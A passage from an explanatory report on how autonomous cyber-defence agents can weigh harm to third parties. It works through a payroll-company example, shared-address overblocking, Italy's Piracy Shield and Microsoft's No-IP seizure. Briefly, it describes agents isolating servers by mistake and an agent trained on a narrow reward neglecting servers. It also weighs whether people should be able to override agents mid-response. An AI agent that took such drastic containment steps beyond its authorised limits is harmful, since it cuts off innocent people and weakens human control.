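10 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 3) × 10 = 18

Putting the backup server ahead of the payroll server raises the cost to 19.5. A company could assign a machine higher importance because customers depend on it, but the formula has no separate term for their losses. It also counts only the time a recovery action takes, not the service the action interrupts.

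For the chosen machine, the language model proposes several commands and simulates the recoveries that might follow. The system runs the commands on the copy, rejects any that fail and picks the one with the shortest expected recovery. It then updates its belief and repeats the process until the machine has recovered.

Gao and colleagues tested the system on a copy of a small network with five servers. They used three attacks, which compromised three, four and five of the servers, and ran each test 50 times. To compare only the choice of commands, they gave every system the same recovery order. Their system recovered the network in about 90% of runs, compared with below 75% for four general models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and between 50% and 65% for two earlier response agents. Its commands also took 15.1% less time to run than those of the general models.

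When the two earlier agents had to choose their own recovery order, their commands took more than twice as long as the new system's. This is the study's most direct evidence that order matters, though it comes from only five servers.

These times are more realistic than the February planner's units because the researchers measured them by running real commands. But they exclude time spent planning, running the language model and checking commands on the copy, so a system could score well even if it spent an hour preparing a two-minute repair.

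The new system also had an advantage in the test because it checked its commands on the same kind of virtual network on which the researchers then scored them. The two earlier agents had no such check, and Gao and colleagues credit the checking for the new system's higher recovery rate. If the copy of a real network were outdated, the system might approve a command that fails, or miss a customer's connection that the command cuts off.

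Its assessment of the situation was also uneven. In the attack that compromised three servers, the model gave each of the two clean servers only a 58% chance of being safe. In separate tests on incident logs, nearly half of its reports of lateral movement were wrong. Such errors could lead it to predict that an attack will spread where it can't, and to interrupt a healthy machine before containing a compromised one.

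The February planner takes 20 minutes per plan, which is too slow for the first response to a fast intruder, and the August study does not report a planning time. Planners like these suit the recovery better. A payroll company could use a simple threshold to decide when to revoke sessions or isolate the server, then use a slower planner to order the repairs.

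## Estimating harm to outside parties

A reward function that includes the employees' losses would give a higher score to the plan that pays them. But the agent can't get a figure for those losses from a log, and it may have no record of who the outside parties are. Its designers therefore have to estimate outside harm beforehand, for each action and each important machine. The agent can then adjust the estimate for current circumstances, such as whether wages are due.

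### The calculation

For each action, the designers add up the harm to every affected group and subtract the harm that the action spares the same people:

net outside harm = Σ (N × q × ℓ) − (p × e × U)

N is the number of people in a group, q the chance that the action causes them a loss, and ℓ the loss per person. As before, p is the chance that the intrusion is real, and e is the share of its damage that the action prevents. U is the loss an unchecked intruder would cause the outside parties. A negative result means the action leaves them better off on balance.

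The designers find the groups by extending the dependency map beyond the organisation. The FBI advises organisations to keep a simple map of the systems, suppliers and business functions that would suffer if someone restricted or shut down an essential service. The payroll company's map stopped at the client portal because the company had no costs of its own beyond that point. A map of outside harm continues from the payment run to the 200 client firms, their 10,000 employees, and the landlords and lenders those employees pay.

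*Oh, What a Fragile Web We Weave* (Kashaf, Zarate and colleagues, 2018), a study of how websites rely on other companies, defines useful terms for such a map. A service depends directly on any other service it uses. A dependency is exclusive if the service has no alternative of the same kind, and transitive if it runs through an intermediate provider by a chain of exclusive dependencies. Exclusivity matters because a client firm that can pay its staff by hand will not pass the whole outage on to them. The chain has no natural end, but designers can stop following it once the next group's losses are too small to change the ranking.

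The loss per person depends on how long the interruption lasts, but is rarely proportional to it. A two-hour outage in the morning may not harm the employees, but one that spans the bank's deadline delays everyone's wages by a day. The map should therefore include each group's deadline and the time until the effects end, which may be well after the agent lifts its block.

An action often harms everyone in a group or no one. A 50% chance of delaying wages for all 10,000 people in a group has the same expected number of late payments as a certain delay for 5,000, but the actual number will be either 10,000 or zero.

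The last term should include only the intruder's harm to outside parties. The expected-loss rule already counts the company's own losses, so including them here would count the same benefit twice. Without this term, every action would look worse for outsiders than doing nothing, even when an intruder is about to steal their bank details.

Designers can test part of the map. The FBI suggests trying out a protection on one service and then repeating an everyday task, such as a customer paying a bill, to confirm that it still works. It also asks organisations to record which dependent services they tested and whether anything failed downstream. These tests can reveal undocumented dependencies, but a test on a quiet day won't show what would happen on a busy one, such as payday.

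### Websites that share an address

A company can look up its own customers, but an agent that blocks an IP address can't tell from the address how many websites or people use it.

An older study found that the harm from such blocks was usually small. Hoang, Niaki and colleagues (2020), in *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade*, looked up the addresses of 8.6 million popular domains in the summer of 2019. They compared the results with five blocklists (lists of addresses to refuse traffic from or to) published by FireHOL, an open-source firewall project:

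| Blocklist | What it lists | Addresses listed | Listed addresses that hosted a domain in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Well-known hostile addresses, with the fewest false positives | 624,564,857 | 3,587 |
| Level 2 | Addresses recently caught guessing passwords | 35,371 | 816 |
| Level 3 | Addresses reported as malicious in the past 30 days | 37,743 | 571 |
| Level 4 | Addresses linked to many kinds of attack, with more false positives | 9,401,369 | 21,224 |
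| Ads | Advertising services and trackers | 13,422 | 595 |

Almost half of the matching addresses hosted a single domain, and fewer than 10% hosted more than 100. Level 1 had the largest share of single-domain addresses. Level 4 had the second largest, despite its reputation for mistakes. Hoang and colleagues concluded that carefully compiled lists caused minimal collateral damage.

That conclusion depends on counting addresses instead of websites. If 50 of 100 blocked addresses hosted one site each, 41 hosted ten and nine hosted 10,000, the average block would hit about 900 sites. These counts are invented, but they fit the study's percentages. In the study's own data, about 70% of the addresses hosted a single domain, but only 17.5% of the domains had an address to themselves, and 20% shared one with more than 1,000 others. The figures also leave out people who browse the web from a listed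 address.

Newer measurements show much more sharing. In *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues used data from early 2025 on .com, .net and .org domains. Only 0.2% of these domains had their own address, and only 16% of the addresses that hosted any of them hosted just one. The busiest address with live websites served nearly 10 million domains. Many other domains were parked (registered but unused), so losing them would harm hardly anyone.

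The two studies counted different sets of domains, so the fall from 70% to 16% overstates the change. The ten-year series in the newer paper is a better guide. In 2015, the busiest 0.9% of addresses held 80% of the domains, and by 2024 the busiest 0.2% did. An agent that relied on the 2019 figures today would probably underestimate how many domains a block affects.

### People who share an address

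Internet providers ran short of IP addresses years ago, so many use carrier-grade network address translation to put a large number of customers behind one address. The customers usually don't know about it. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, an October 2025 article from the web-infrastructure company Cloudflare, estimate that one address can represent hundreds or even thousands of people.

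They also found that existing defences already treat these people worse. Cloudflare's customers limited traffic from shared addresses three times as often as traffic from other addresses. Yet bots sent an average of 7% of the requests from a shared address, compared with 13.1% for other addresses, though the medians were almost equal (4.8% and 4.7%). The likely reason is that a thousand people sharing an address and browsing normally can send as many requests as one attacker.

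Habib and colleagues analysed a sample of one day's requests to Cloudflare in February 2025. After they removed bots, 5% of addresses accounted for 55% of the requests. In Seychelles, a single address sent 84% of the requests. Request counts are only a rough guide to the number of people, but a website that blocked that address could lose most of its visitors from the country.

An agent may not be able to guess reliably from the country or type of network how many people share an address. Giotsas and Fayed argue that sharing is heaviest where there are many users and few addresses, as in much of Africa and South Asia. But Habib, Fayed and colleagues found that addresses per person, mobile use and the dominance of one provider hardly predicted how concentrated a country's traffic was. They conclude that nobody can identify the most exposed users in advance.

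Checking individual addresses works better. Cloudflare trained a classifier on about 200,000 addresses known to use carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT), 180,000 used by VPNs and proxies, and 900,000 ordinary ones. The classifier labelled 98% of test addresses correctly. Network operators sometimes put "cgnat" or a similar label in the names they give their addresses. This is one of the public clues behind the training data, and an agent can use it without access to Cloudflare's traffic.

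The harm also depends on where the block applies. Suppose that 1,000 people share an address and 2% of them want to use a particular bank in the next hour. If the bank's agent blocks the address at the bank's own firewall, it inconveniences about 20 people. If the internet provider disconnects the address at the agent's request, all 1,000 lose their connection. (These numbers are invented.)

### Services that rest on a few providers

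An outage can also spread between websites that have different addresses but use the same supplier. In October 2016, attackers flooded Dyn, a company that ran part of the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numeric addresses. Twitter, Spotify and PayPal became unreachable for many people on the US East Coast, although nobody had attacked those sites.

Kashaf and colleagues then examined how the 100,000 most popular websites relied on DNS providers, content delivery networks (which serve copies of a site from many locations) and certificate authorities (which issue the certificates used for encrypted connections). About 58% of the websites used an outside DNS provider, and almost all of those had no second provider. The failure of the ten largest providers of a service could affect between 25% and 46% of the sites. The number of sites that relied exclusively on a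 provider sometimes rose tenfold when the study included indirect dependencies, in which a site's supplier relies on that provider.

In the study's worst case, an attack on less popular websites affects up to 20% of the top 100,000 through the suppliers they share. For an agent, the equivalent mistake would be shutting down a supplier's system to stop one malicious customer. The 20% is an upper limit, because the researchers couldn't see how much traffic each supplier could withstand. They also measured from one location and saw only the dependencies visible from outside.

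The figures are eight years old, and many sites have changed supplier since. The nearest recent figure comes from Habib and colleagues, who found that five companies served 49% of the top million domains in 2025. That figure covers only hosting and delivery dependencies, so we can't tell from it whether the 20% has risen or fallen.

### Websites blocked by mistake in Italy

Italy's Piracy Shield provides evidence of what blocks actually hit, which all these studies only estimate. It is a copyright system built to stop illegal football streams, but it works much like an autonomous agent with a fixed playbook. A rights holder reports an IP address or a domain, and Italian internet providers must block it within 30 minutes. Neither the regulator nor the providers check the report first.

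In February 2024, a mistaken block on one Cloudflare address made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. That October, another mistaken block, on part of Google's network, made Google Drive and YouTube unavailable for several hours. The effects lasted into the next day because other computers had stored the blocked DNS answer.

The regulator doesn't publish its blocklist. Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, in *90th Minute*, a 2025 study, worked from a leaked copy, which they checked against two official or industry lookup tools. By June 2025 it held 10,918 addresses and more than 42,000 domain names. They found 7,114 other names that these blocks still affected wholly or partly. Only 1,931 answered when the researchers tried to open them:

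- 510 had nothing to do with streaming, including a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery;
- 617 did offer streams;
- 804 were impossible to classify, often because the page was empty or closed to visitors.

The number of wrongly blocked sites among these names is therefore at least 510, and could in principle be several thousand. Sommese and colleagues call their results a lower bound because they couldn't see every domain and didn't measure the effect on email or other services used without a browser.

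Of the 510 confirmed cases, 131 addresses accounted for 508. Most blocks did no harm that the researchers could confirm, and on average about one website was affected for every 21 blocked addresses. A designer who assumed the average harm for every block would not have anticipated the one that affected 40,000 sites.

The blocks also lasted far too long. A football match lasts about two hours, but the affected names stayed blocked for about 320 days on average. By then an address may belong to somebody else. Of 453 addresses that new users had leased after the block, 451 were still on the list. An estimate of N based on who uses an address today will miss these people, so each block needs an expiry date or repeated checks.

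### Microsoft's seizure of No-IP's domains

In 2014 Microsoft took action against the company No-IP to combat malicious software, and underestimated the harm to outside parties. No-IP offered dynamic DNS, which gives a home computer a fixed name even though its internet address keeps changing. People used the service to reach security cameras and small servers, but criminals also used it to control computers they had infected. Several of the parties later published their own accounts of the case.

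In *Microsoft takes on global cybercrime epidemic in tenth malware disruption*, Boscovich (2014) explained why Microsoft sought control of No-IP's domains. Microsoft had detected two related families of malware more than 7.4 million times in a year, and 93% of the infections that relied on dynamic DNS used No-IP's domains. A US court let Microsoft take control of 23 of those domains without warning No-IP. Microsoft planned to run the domains' name servers itself, divert the malicious traffic and let the rest through.

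Under this plan, innocent customers would notice nothing. According to the EFF, a digital-rights group whose analyst used No-IP himself, Microsoft told the court it would allow traffic to other subdomains "if there are any such sub-domains at all". A reader's comment on DShield's *Microsoft No-IP Takedown* (2014) quotes a further claim from the filing, that No-IP's owner "will suffer no harm".

The takeover began on 30 June. The malicious networks went down, as Microsoft intended, but so did millions of innocent names. According to No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014), Microsoft had misconfigured its servers, which couldn't answer the billions of queries that No-IP normally received each day. Microsoft blamed a technical error and has not given a comparable count of the damage. The accounts differ on almost every number:

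| | Microsoft's account | No-IP's account |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious hostnames | More than 18,400 | Microsoft cited 22,000; only a fraction were still active |
| Innocent hostnames cut off | No figure | 4 million at first, later nearly 5 million |
| Customers affected | "Some", later "a number of" | 1.8 million |
| Service restored | 6 a.m. Pacific time on 1 July | Within a day of No-IP regaining its domains on 2 and 3 July |

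Krebs on Security (2014) is the source for the figures of 18,400 and 4 million, and for No-IP's count of a little over 2,000 active malicious names. The Register's *We didn't mean to steamroller legit No-IP users* (2014) carried Microsoft's statement that it had restored all service on the second day, which No-IP says was false. *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014), an independent report from 8 July, supports a longer outage, with the last users back online after nearly a week.

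The EFF calculated that the seizure was 99.6% overbroad, comparing 18,000 malicious hostnames with 5 million innocent ones. The number of innocent hostnames is disputed, and No-IP had an interest in a high count and Microsoft in a low one. Some of the 5 million were probably idle, and the number of hostnames isn't the number of people affected. But the dispute hardly changes the result, because with 4 million innocent hostnames the, seizure would still have been more than 99% overbroad.

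Microsoft's estimate failed because it left out the chance that the filter would not work. With 5 million innocent names at risk, a 1% chance of failure means an expected 50,000 names cut off, more than twice the number of malicious ones. Microsoft therefore needed to test its servers under No-IP's normal load before the takeover. The seizure may still have been justified, since a name that controls infected computers may do far more harm than the loss of an ordinary one.

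Microsoft also didn't ask No-IP, which knew how many customers it had and how many queries they sent. No-IP says that an email to its abuse team would have been enough to get the malicious names removed. Microsoft had argued for secrecy so that the criminals wouldn't escape, but the settlement on 9 July acknowledged that No-IP's owner had not knowingly taken part. Two weeks after the seizure, a witness at a US Senate hearing named collateral damage among the main risks of such takedowns (Peters, 2014, *Senate Hearing Calls for Changes to Cybercrime Law*).

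### Why rare, severe losses need their own figure

Most of No-IP's customers probably lost little. But in a press release about the toll, No-IP (2014) quoted a man who used its service to watch over his ageing father through a security camera, so the father could live fairly independently. Nobody could have told from a list of 5 million hostnames that one of them mattered in this way.

An average can hide rare, severe harms. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent blocks addresses 1,000 times. In 999 cases the block costs outsiders $100, and in one it stops an ambulance service from receiving calls, at a cost of $10 million. The average is about $10,100, which is far from the harm in any single case. The average is also hard to estimate from experience. If each block has a one in 1,000 chance of causing the severe harm, an agent has a 61% chance of making 500 blocks without causing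 it. Its records would then show an average harm of $100.

Harm to hospitals and emergency services is harder to estimate because it can be irreversible and can rise steeply with time. A ward can work on paper for an hour but may have to turn patients away after a day. An estimate based on the average harm from a delayed blood test would have missed the death that the Synnovis attack contributed to.

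Designers can deal with this by recording a second figure for each action, such as the average of the worst 1% of outcomes. In the ambulance example, that is about $1 million, a hundred times the overall average. This figure still depends on the guess that the severe case happens one time in 1,000. If nobody can defend that guess, it is safer to mark the action as one that could stop an emergency service than to hide the uncertainty in an average.

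Severe losses are also more likely when one mistake reaches many organisations at once. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was caused by a faulty update to security software used by many organisations, rather than by an agent's decision. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. TechTarget reported that it halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies. Counting devices would have understated the harm, because so many of them ran essential services. A vendor whose agent protects thousands of customers has to consider the chance that the agent makes the same mistake for all of them on the same day.

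### When the dependents are unknown

It is easy to mistake a gap in the dependency map for the absence of a dependency. Sommese and colleagues point out that even operators of critical services may not know all their own dependencies, so the map will always have some gaps.

One remedy is to estimate how many people an address serves from what is known about similar addresses. If one in ten addresses of a certain kind serves 1,000 people and the rest serve one each, the expected number is about 101, whereas an agent that assumed the typical case would use one. The agent can refine the estimate by looking up which domains the address hosts and whether it appears to use carrier-grade network address translation, which takes little time if the company has the data ready.

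If there is time, the agent or a staff member can ask the owner. A hosting company can say whether a machine is used by one customer or hundreds, and may be able to suspend only the malicious customer. Asking could alert an attacker if the owner is complicit, but the No-IP case suggests defenders sometimes overestimate this risk.

If the agent has to act before anyone can tell it who would be affected, it can choose an action whose worst case is small. Blocking one kind of traffic from an address for ten minutes limits how many people are affected and how much they lose, whoever they are. The agent can use the ten minutes to find out more. Extending the block should require new evidence, or a series of short blocks will add up to a long one.

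A lack of complaints is poor evidence that a block is harmless. In May 2024, a Portuguese hosting company in the Piracy Shield study noticed that its email no longer reached customers in Italy. It solved the problem by getting a new IP address from its supplier, and never learned that Piracy Shield had blocked the old one in February. The block affected 325 domain names for 16 days, and the system's operators heard nothing about it. An agent's operator can make complaints more likely by showing blocked visitors a notice with a contact address, but someone whose email disappears won't see it.

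### What military methods offer

Armed forces have long estimated how many bystanders an attack might hurt. Planners using the US military's published method for bombs and missiles answer five questions. Have they positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected sites within range of the weapon's effects? Would another weapon or method harm them less and still achieve the aim? If not, how many civilians would the attack probably kill or injure? Would that toll be excessive, or does a more senior commander have to decide?

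To estimate a cyber action's harm to outside parties, designers need a map of the services that depend on the target. For a physical strike, planners draw a circle around the target, with a radius based on weapons tests and modelling, and count the people inside. A cyber action has no such radius, since isolating a server may stop a clinic on another continent and leave the office next door untouched. Designers also have much less test data on how often dependent services fail than planners have on the effects of weapons.

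The military definition of harm is also too narrow for a company. In the law of armed conflict, collateral damage means civilian deaths and injuries, and damage to civilian property. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, does not count inconvenience or stress as collateral damage. By that standard, paying 10,000 people a day late would probably not count either.

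The order of the questions is still useful, because planners have to look for a milder method before they estimate casualties. Another useful practice is the no-strike list of hospitals and other protected places, which planners compile before any attack. A company could keep a similar list of the machines, addresses and suppliers that hospitals or emergency services rely on. Its agent could check the list in milliseconds, even when it has no time to estimate harm.

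### The payroll company's outside harm

The payroll company can now fill in the missing figures, which are invented like the rest of the example. If the wages arrive a day late, the 10,000 employees lose $20 each on average, or $200,000 together. Isolating the server has a 50% chance of causing the delay, because staff may not reconnect it before the bank's deadline. The expected harm is:

10,000 × 0.5 × $20 = $100,000

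Blocking unfamiliar addresses delays the wages only if the bank has changed its address, which has a one-in-three chance, and staff then fail to lift the block in time. If they fail 15% of the time, the chance of a delay is 5% and the expected harm is $10,000. Revoking the account's sessions has a 0.5% chance of delaying the wages, because the payment software might run under that account, so its expected harm is $1,000.

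An unchecked intruder would cost the same people $100,000, mainly through stolen bank details and redirected wages. The chance of an intrusion is 60%, so their expected loss is $60,000 if the agent only watches. The table is based on the assumption that each action reduces their losses by the same percentage as the company's.

| Action | Harm from the action | Intruder's harm averted | Intruder's harm remaining | Total expected outside loss |
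|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | $0 | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Revoke the account's sessions | $1,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $31,000 |
| Block unfamiliar addresses | $10,000 | $42,000 | $18,000 | $28,000 |
| Isolate the server | $100,000 | $57,000 | $3,000 | $103,000 |

Blocking is the best action for the outside parties, while isolation, which had the highest net benefit for the company, is the worst. More evidence of an intrusion wouldn't change that, since even if an intrusion were certain, isolation would spare the employees $95,000 and cost them $100,000. But if the chance of an intrusion were below 45%, revoking the sessions, the other milder action, would be better for the outside parties than blocking.

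The result depends heavily on the 50% chance of a delay. If the company practised reconnecting the server and cut that chance to 25%, isolation would cost the employees $50,000. At a 60% chance of an intrusion, isolation would then be slightly better for them than watching, but still worse than blocking.

The $20 average also hides large differences between employees. Perhaps 9,000 would lose $5 each in time and trouble, 950 would pay $100 each in late fees and overdraft charges, and 50 would lose $1,200 each because they missed a payment they couldn't make up. Those 50 would bear 30% of the total loss, and the payroll company has no record of who they are.

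## Weighing outside harm in the ranking

Isolating the server would be best for the payroll company, but blocking unfamiliar addresses would be best for the employees. To choose between these actions, the agent needs a rule for how much other people's losses count.

### Why the company's own losses mislead it

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision an externality. A factory that doesn't pay for the damage its smoke does will produce too much smoke. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) applies the same thinking to computer networks, whose machines belong to people with different interests.

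A defender that ignores outside harm undervalues both stopping the intruder, who would also hurt other people, and keeping the service running. These mistakes have opposite effects on its willingness to contain an intrusion. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models the first mistake for firms deciding how widely to deploy AI. If a breach has probability p and costs the firm L and outsiders a further e × L, the expected damage to everyone is (1 + e) × p × L. A firm that ignores e may deploy more AI than is good for everyone else.

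In the invented payroll example, e is 0.2 because an unchecked intruder would cost the company $500,000 and its employees $100,000. But Choi's model has no term for harm that the response causes. Isolating the server costs the company $60,000 and the employees an expected $100,000, so the same ratio for isolation is 1.67. The company's accounts therefore omit a much larger share of the cost of isolation than of the breach, and isolation ranks too high.

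A trained agent can learn the same neglect from its reward function. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, removed a database, a web server and a login server from the reward in a standard simulation. The trained agent protected the rest of the network but left those three about as exposed as an agent that only watched did. All three belonged to the defender, but an agent could neglect a customer's server in the same way.

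*Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure* objects that an externality doesn't prove a market has failed. The 200 client firms, for example, could demand penalties for late wages, and the company would then count those penalties as its own costs. Demanding penalties is harder for the employees, who have no contract with the company, and impossible for the unknown owner of a hijacked router.

Customers may also prefer an agent that puts them first. Stanford Magazine's *The Dangers of (Self-)Driving Cars* (2018) describes surveys from 2016 in which people said that driverless cars should sacrifice their passengers for the greater good, but that they wouldn't buy one that did. Security vendors might have the same trouble selling an agent that let its customers be harmed to protect third parties.

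### A weight in the score

The simplest correction adds outside effects to the company's net benefit:

score = company's net benefit + w × (outside harm averted − outside harm caused)

The weight w sets how much a dollar of other people's losses counts. At 0 the agent ignores these losses, and at 1 it counts them as much as the company's own.

| Action | Company's net benefit (w = 0) | Net effect on outsiders | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 2 |
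|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Revoke the account's sessions | $145,000 | +$29,000 | $159,500 | $174,000 | $203,000 |
| Block unfamiliar addresses | $190,000 | +$32,000 | **$206,000** | **$222,000** | **$254,000** |
| Isolate the server | **$225,000** | −$43,000 | $203,500 | $182,000 | $139,000 |

Blocking replaces isolation as the first choice when the weight on outside harm exceeds about 0.47. The company doesn't have to choose an exact weight above that, since the first choice stays the same.

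The weight also changes how much evidence isolation needs. At w = 1, isolation averts 95% of a combined loss of $600,000 and costs $160,000, so it beats watching only when:

p × 0.95 × $600,000 > $160,000

That requires a p of about 28%, compared with 12.6% when the company counts only harm to itself. The detector's alert alone puts p just below that threshold. Isolation is the best of the four actions only if p exceeds 87%, up from 32%.

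A weighted score counts small harms as well as large ones, and it gives an action credit for preventing harm to outsiders. But a large enough gain for the company can outweigh almost any harm to them. If the intruder threatened the company with a loss of $5 million, isolation would rank first at any weight below about 9.5. That might be the right choice, but the total doesn't show who bears the harm. *Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on air defence, points out that a system can reduce risk overall and still behave unacceptably under specific conditions.

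Designers of reinforcement learning agents usually fix the weight before training. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence*, O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues (2024) trained eleven agents, each with a different balance between keeping an attacker out and keeping services available to simulated users. Restoring a machine removed the attacker but stopped services that users wanted.

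| Weight on users | User access (higher is better) | Defence score (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,360 | −687 |
| 0.6 | 4,817 | −1,159 |
| 1 | 5,498 | −4,577 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.6 doubled access and weakened defence only modestly. Raising it to 1 added only 14% more access and made the defence score about four times worse. The best compromise was therefore well away from both extremes, though each weight needed its own training run of about four hours.

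Mujtaba and colleagues tried to avoid retraining the agent by mixing its choices during the attack with those of a second rule that favoured the three neglected servers. Giving the second rule a moderate share of control reduced the original reward only slightly, while giving it full control reduced the reward much more. They also tried adding a bonus for protecting those servers to the reward during training. The bonus worked well on a network of 16 machines, where about 91% of the agent's decisions favoured the servers, but its effect fell sharply on the largest networks, of up to 61 machines, while mixing remained effective.

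Part of that success is automatic, because an agent that follows the second rule half the time will make protective choices about half the time. The reduced damage to the servers is better evidence. The mixing share sets how often the agent favours the servers, regardless of what is at stake in each decision, so it is not the same as w.

### A ceiling on outside harm

A ceiling rules out any action that would cause more than a set amount of outside harm, however much the action would save the company. The agent then picks whichever remaining action has the highest net benefit for the company. For the payroll company, the effect of a $50,000 ceiling depends on what the company measures.

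| What the ceiling limits | Watch | Revoke | Block | Isolate | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm the action causes | $0 | $1,000 | $10,000 | **$100,000** | Block |
| Harm caused minus harm averted | $0 | −$29,000 | −$32,000 | $43,000 | Isolate |
| Total expected outside loss | **$60,000** | $31,000 | $28,000 | **$103,000** | Block |

Bold figures exceed the ceiling. The second version permits isolation, and the third rules out watching. All three versions apply the ceiling to expected harm. A ceiling on the worst outcome would rule out everything except watching, because each of the other actions has some chance of delaying all the wages, at a cost of $200,000. It would rule out even revoking the sessions, which has only a 0.5% chance of causing that delay.

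Staff can check a ceiling before any attack and explain it to a client in one sentence. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose a broader kind of limit, borrowed from the rules for self-driving cars. An organisation lists what its agent may do, to which machines, at what times and around what data. In their example, the agent may isolate a test machine but may never revoke every credential in an organisation. The agent may temporarily take an action that the list normally forbids if there is a severe ransomware warning and a recent integrity check.

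The limit works best when the software never offers the agent a forbidden action. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restricts an agent this way, but it derives the permitted actions from a learned map of causes in the investigation rather than from estimates of outside harm.

A ceiling works poorly when an action's expected harm is close to the limit. If the chance of a delay were 25%, isolation would cause exactly $50,000 of expected harm, and a trivial change in the estimate would decide whether the agent could use isolation. A ceiling on each action also lets harm build up. Six blocks that each cause $10,000 of harm would all be allowed, though their $60,000 total exceeds the limit.

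### Discarding options that lose on every count

The company can also compare the actions without choosing a weight or a limit. Blocking is better than watching or revoking the sessions, both for the company and for the employees as a group, so the agent can discard watching and revoking. It keeps isolation because that is best for the company.

This comparison clarifies the choice but doesn't settle it. Isolation gains the company $35,000 more than blocking and costs the employees $75,000 more. A manager who prefers isolation therefore values a dollar of the employees' money at less than 47 cents of the company's.

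The method rules out fewer actions as the company separates more groups. For example, the 50 employees would each lose $1,200 if their wages came late. Blocking carries a 5% chance of a delay, so it costs them an expected $3,000 in total, while their share of the losses from the intrusion is only about $300 if those losses are spread evenly. They would be better off if the agent only watched. Once the company counts them separately, no action is worse than another for every group, so all four are candidates again.

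### Referral to a person

An agent can decide for itself on actions likely to cause little harm and refer those above a set level of harm to someone who may know more. In one of Kang and colleagues' hypothetical cases, an agent sees a program renaming files in bulk, mistakes it for ransomware and isolates the server. The program was part of an approved migration, so customers lose their service needlessly. An analyst who knew about the migration would not have approved the isolation. Kang and colleagues require two people to approve high-impact actions on customer-facing systems, and they want organisations to measure how often a qualified person could intervene in time.

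The drawback of requiring human approval is delay. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, which deals with energy grids, argues that defence at this speed breaks the assumption that people remain central to each decision. Kott doubts that a person could usefully override an agent in the middle of a response, because events pass too quickly and there is too much information to absorb. Kott thinks supervisors should instead adjust the agent's goals and constraints. This is a strong argument against overriding an agent mid-response, but a weaker one against requiring approval before a single drastic step.

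The agent can take a milder action while it waits, as with the phone call to the administrator. At a 60% chance of an intrusion, a ten-minute wait costs the company an expected $24,000. If the agent first blocks unfamiliar addresses and the block prevents 70% of the damage, the expected cost falls to $7,200. The payroll agent could therefore block these addresses at once and refer only the decision to isolate.

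When the agent refers a decision, somebody else has to choose how much weight to give outside harm. A manager who sees only the company's $225,000 will probably approve the isolation, so the request should show the employees' losses next to it. Which manager should decide depends on how the company sets the agent's authority.

### How much other people should count

The case for w = 1 is that a loss is no smaller because it happens to someone else. Equal concern for people may even call for giving some people's losses more weight per dollar, since $1,200 matters more to someone who can't pay the rent than to a company. If every dollar those 50 employees lost to a delay counted five times, isolation's score at w = 1 would fall from $182,000 to $62,000, while blocking's would fall by only $12,000.

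Others think that an agent owes more to the people it works for. A chapter in *Autonomes Fahren*, a book on self-driving cars, notes that an owner may expect a car to value the owner's life above those of strangers. But it adds that the occupants should arguably bear more of the risk because they brought the car onto public roads. The payroll company likewise chose to run the agent. Its duty to its clients doesn't favour isolation much either, since they paid for wages to arrive on time. A duty to protect clients is a better reason for spending the company's own money than for cutting off a stranger.

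Many people also think it worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. If wages stop because the agent isolated the server, the company caused that harm, whereas a thief is responsible for a theft the agent fails to prevent. A designer can reflect this view by giving harm caused a higher weight than harm averted. Doubling the weight on harm caused, while keeping harm averted at 1, cuts isolation's score to $82,000, below revoking at $173,000. Blocking still ranks first at $212,000, and stays there until harm caused counts more than six times as much as harm averted.

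The distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it is not clear-cut here. Braun and colleagues observe that one can blame the attacker even for harm the defence causes, since without an attack nobody would have needed the defence. But they also say that designers partly control that harm, which makes them partly responsible for it. The payroll company is also partly at fault if it fails to protect the bank details, because it collected them and undertook to look after them. This is a reason to keep the weights for the two kinds of harm fairly close.

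Harm to some people could count for less if they consented to the risk. The client firms might accept a contract that lets the company isolate the server for up to a day, perhaps for a lower fee. They can't accept it on behalf of 10,000 employees, who may never have heard of the payroll company. Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2022), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense Introduces Risk*, accept that autonomous defence is becoming essential where people can't respond fast enough, but warn that it may cause harm of a functional, safety, security, ethical or moral kind. Some of that harm can fall on people who neither benefit from the defence nor agreed to its risks, and a contract with somebody else is no reason to discount their losses.

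Compensation changes the company's incentives directly. If the company promised to repay every employee for losses from wage delays caused by its agent, isolation would be worth $125,000 to the company, revoking $144,000 and blocking $180,000. The agent would then choose blocking even if it gave outside harm no weight. But if the company paid only for the delays and not for the thefts, it would be too cautious about isolating. It would prefer isolation to watching only above a 34% chance of an intrusion, compared with 28% when everyone's losses count equally. Compensation also has to reach people whose losses the company may never hear about, and it comes too late for someone who has already lost a home or died.

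### Losses that are hard to price

A common objection is that safety and privacy have no price, so a formula in dollars misrepresents them. In the payroll example, the intruder's harm is valued at $100,000 for 10,000 people, or $10 each, which is half the cost of a late payday. Someone whose bank details were stolen might think that absurdly low.

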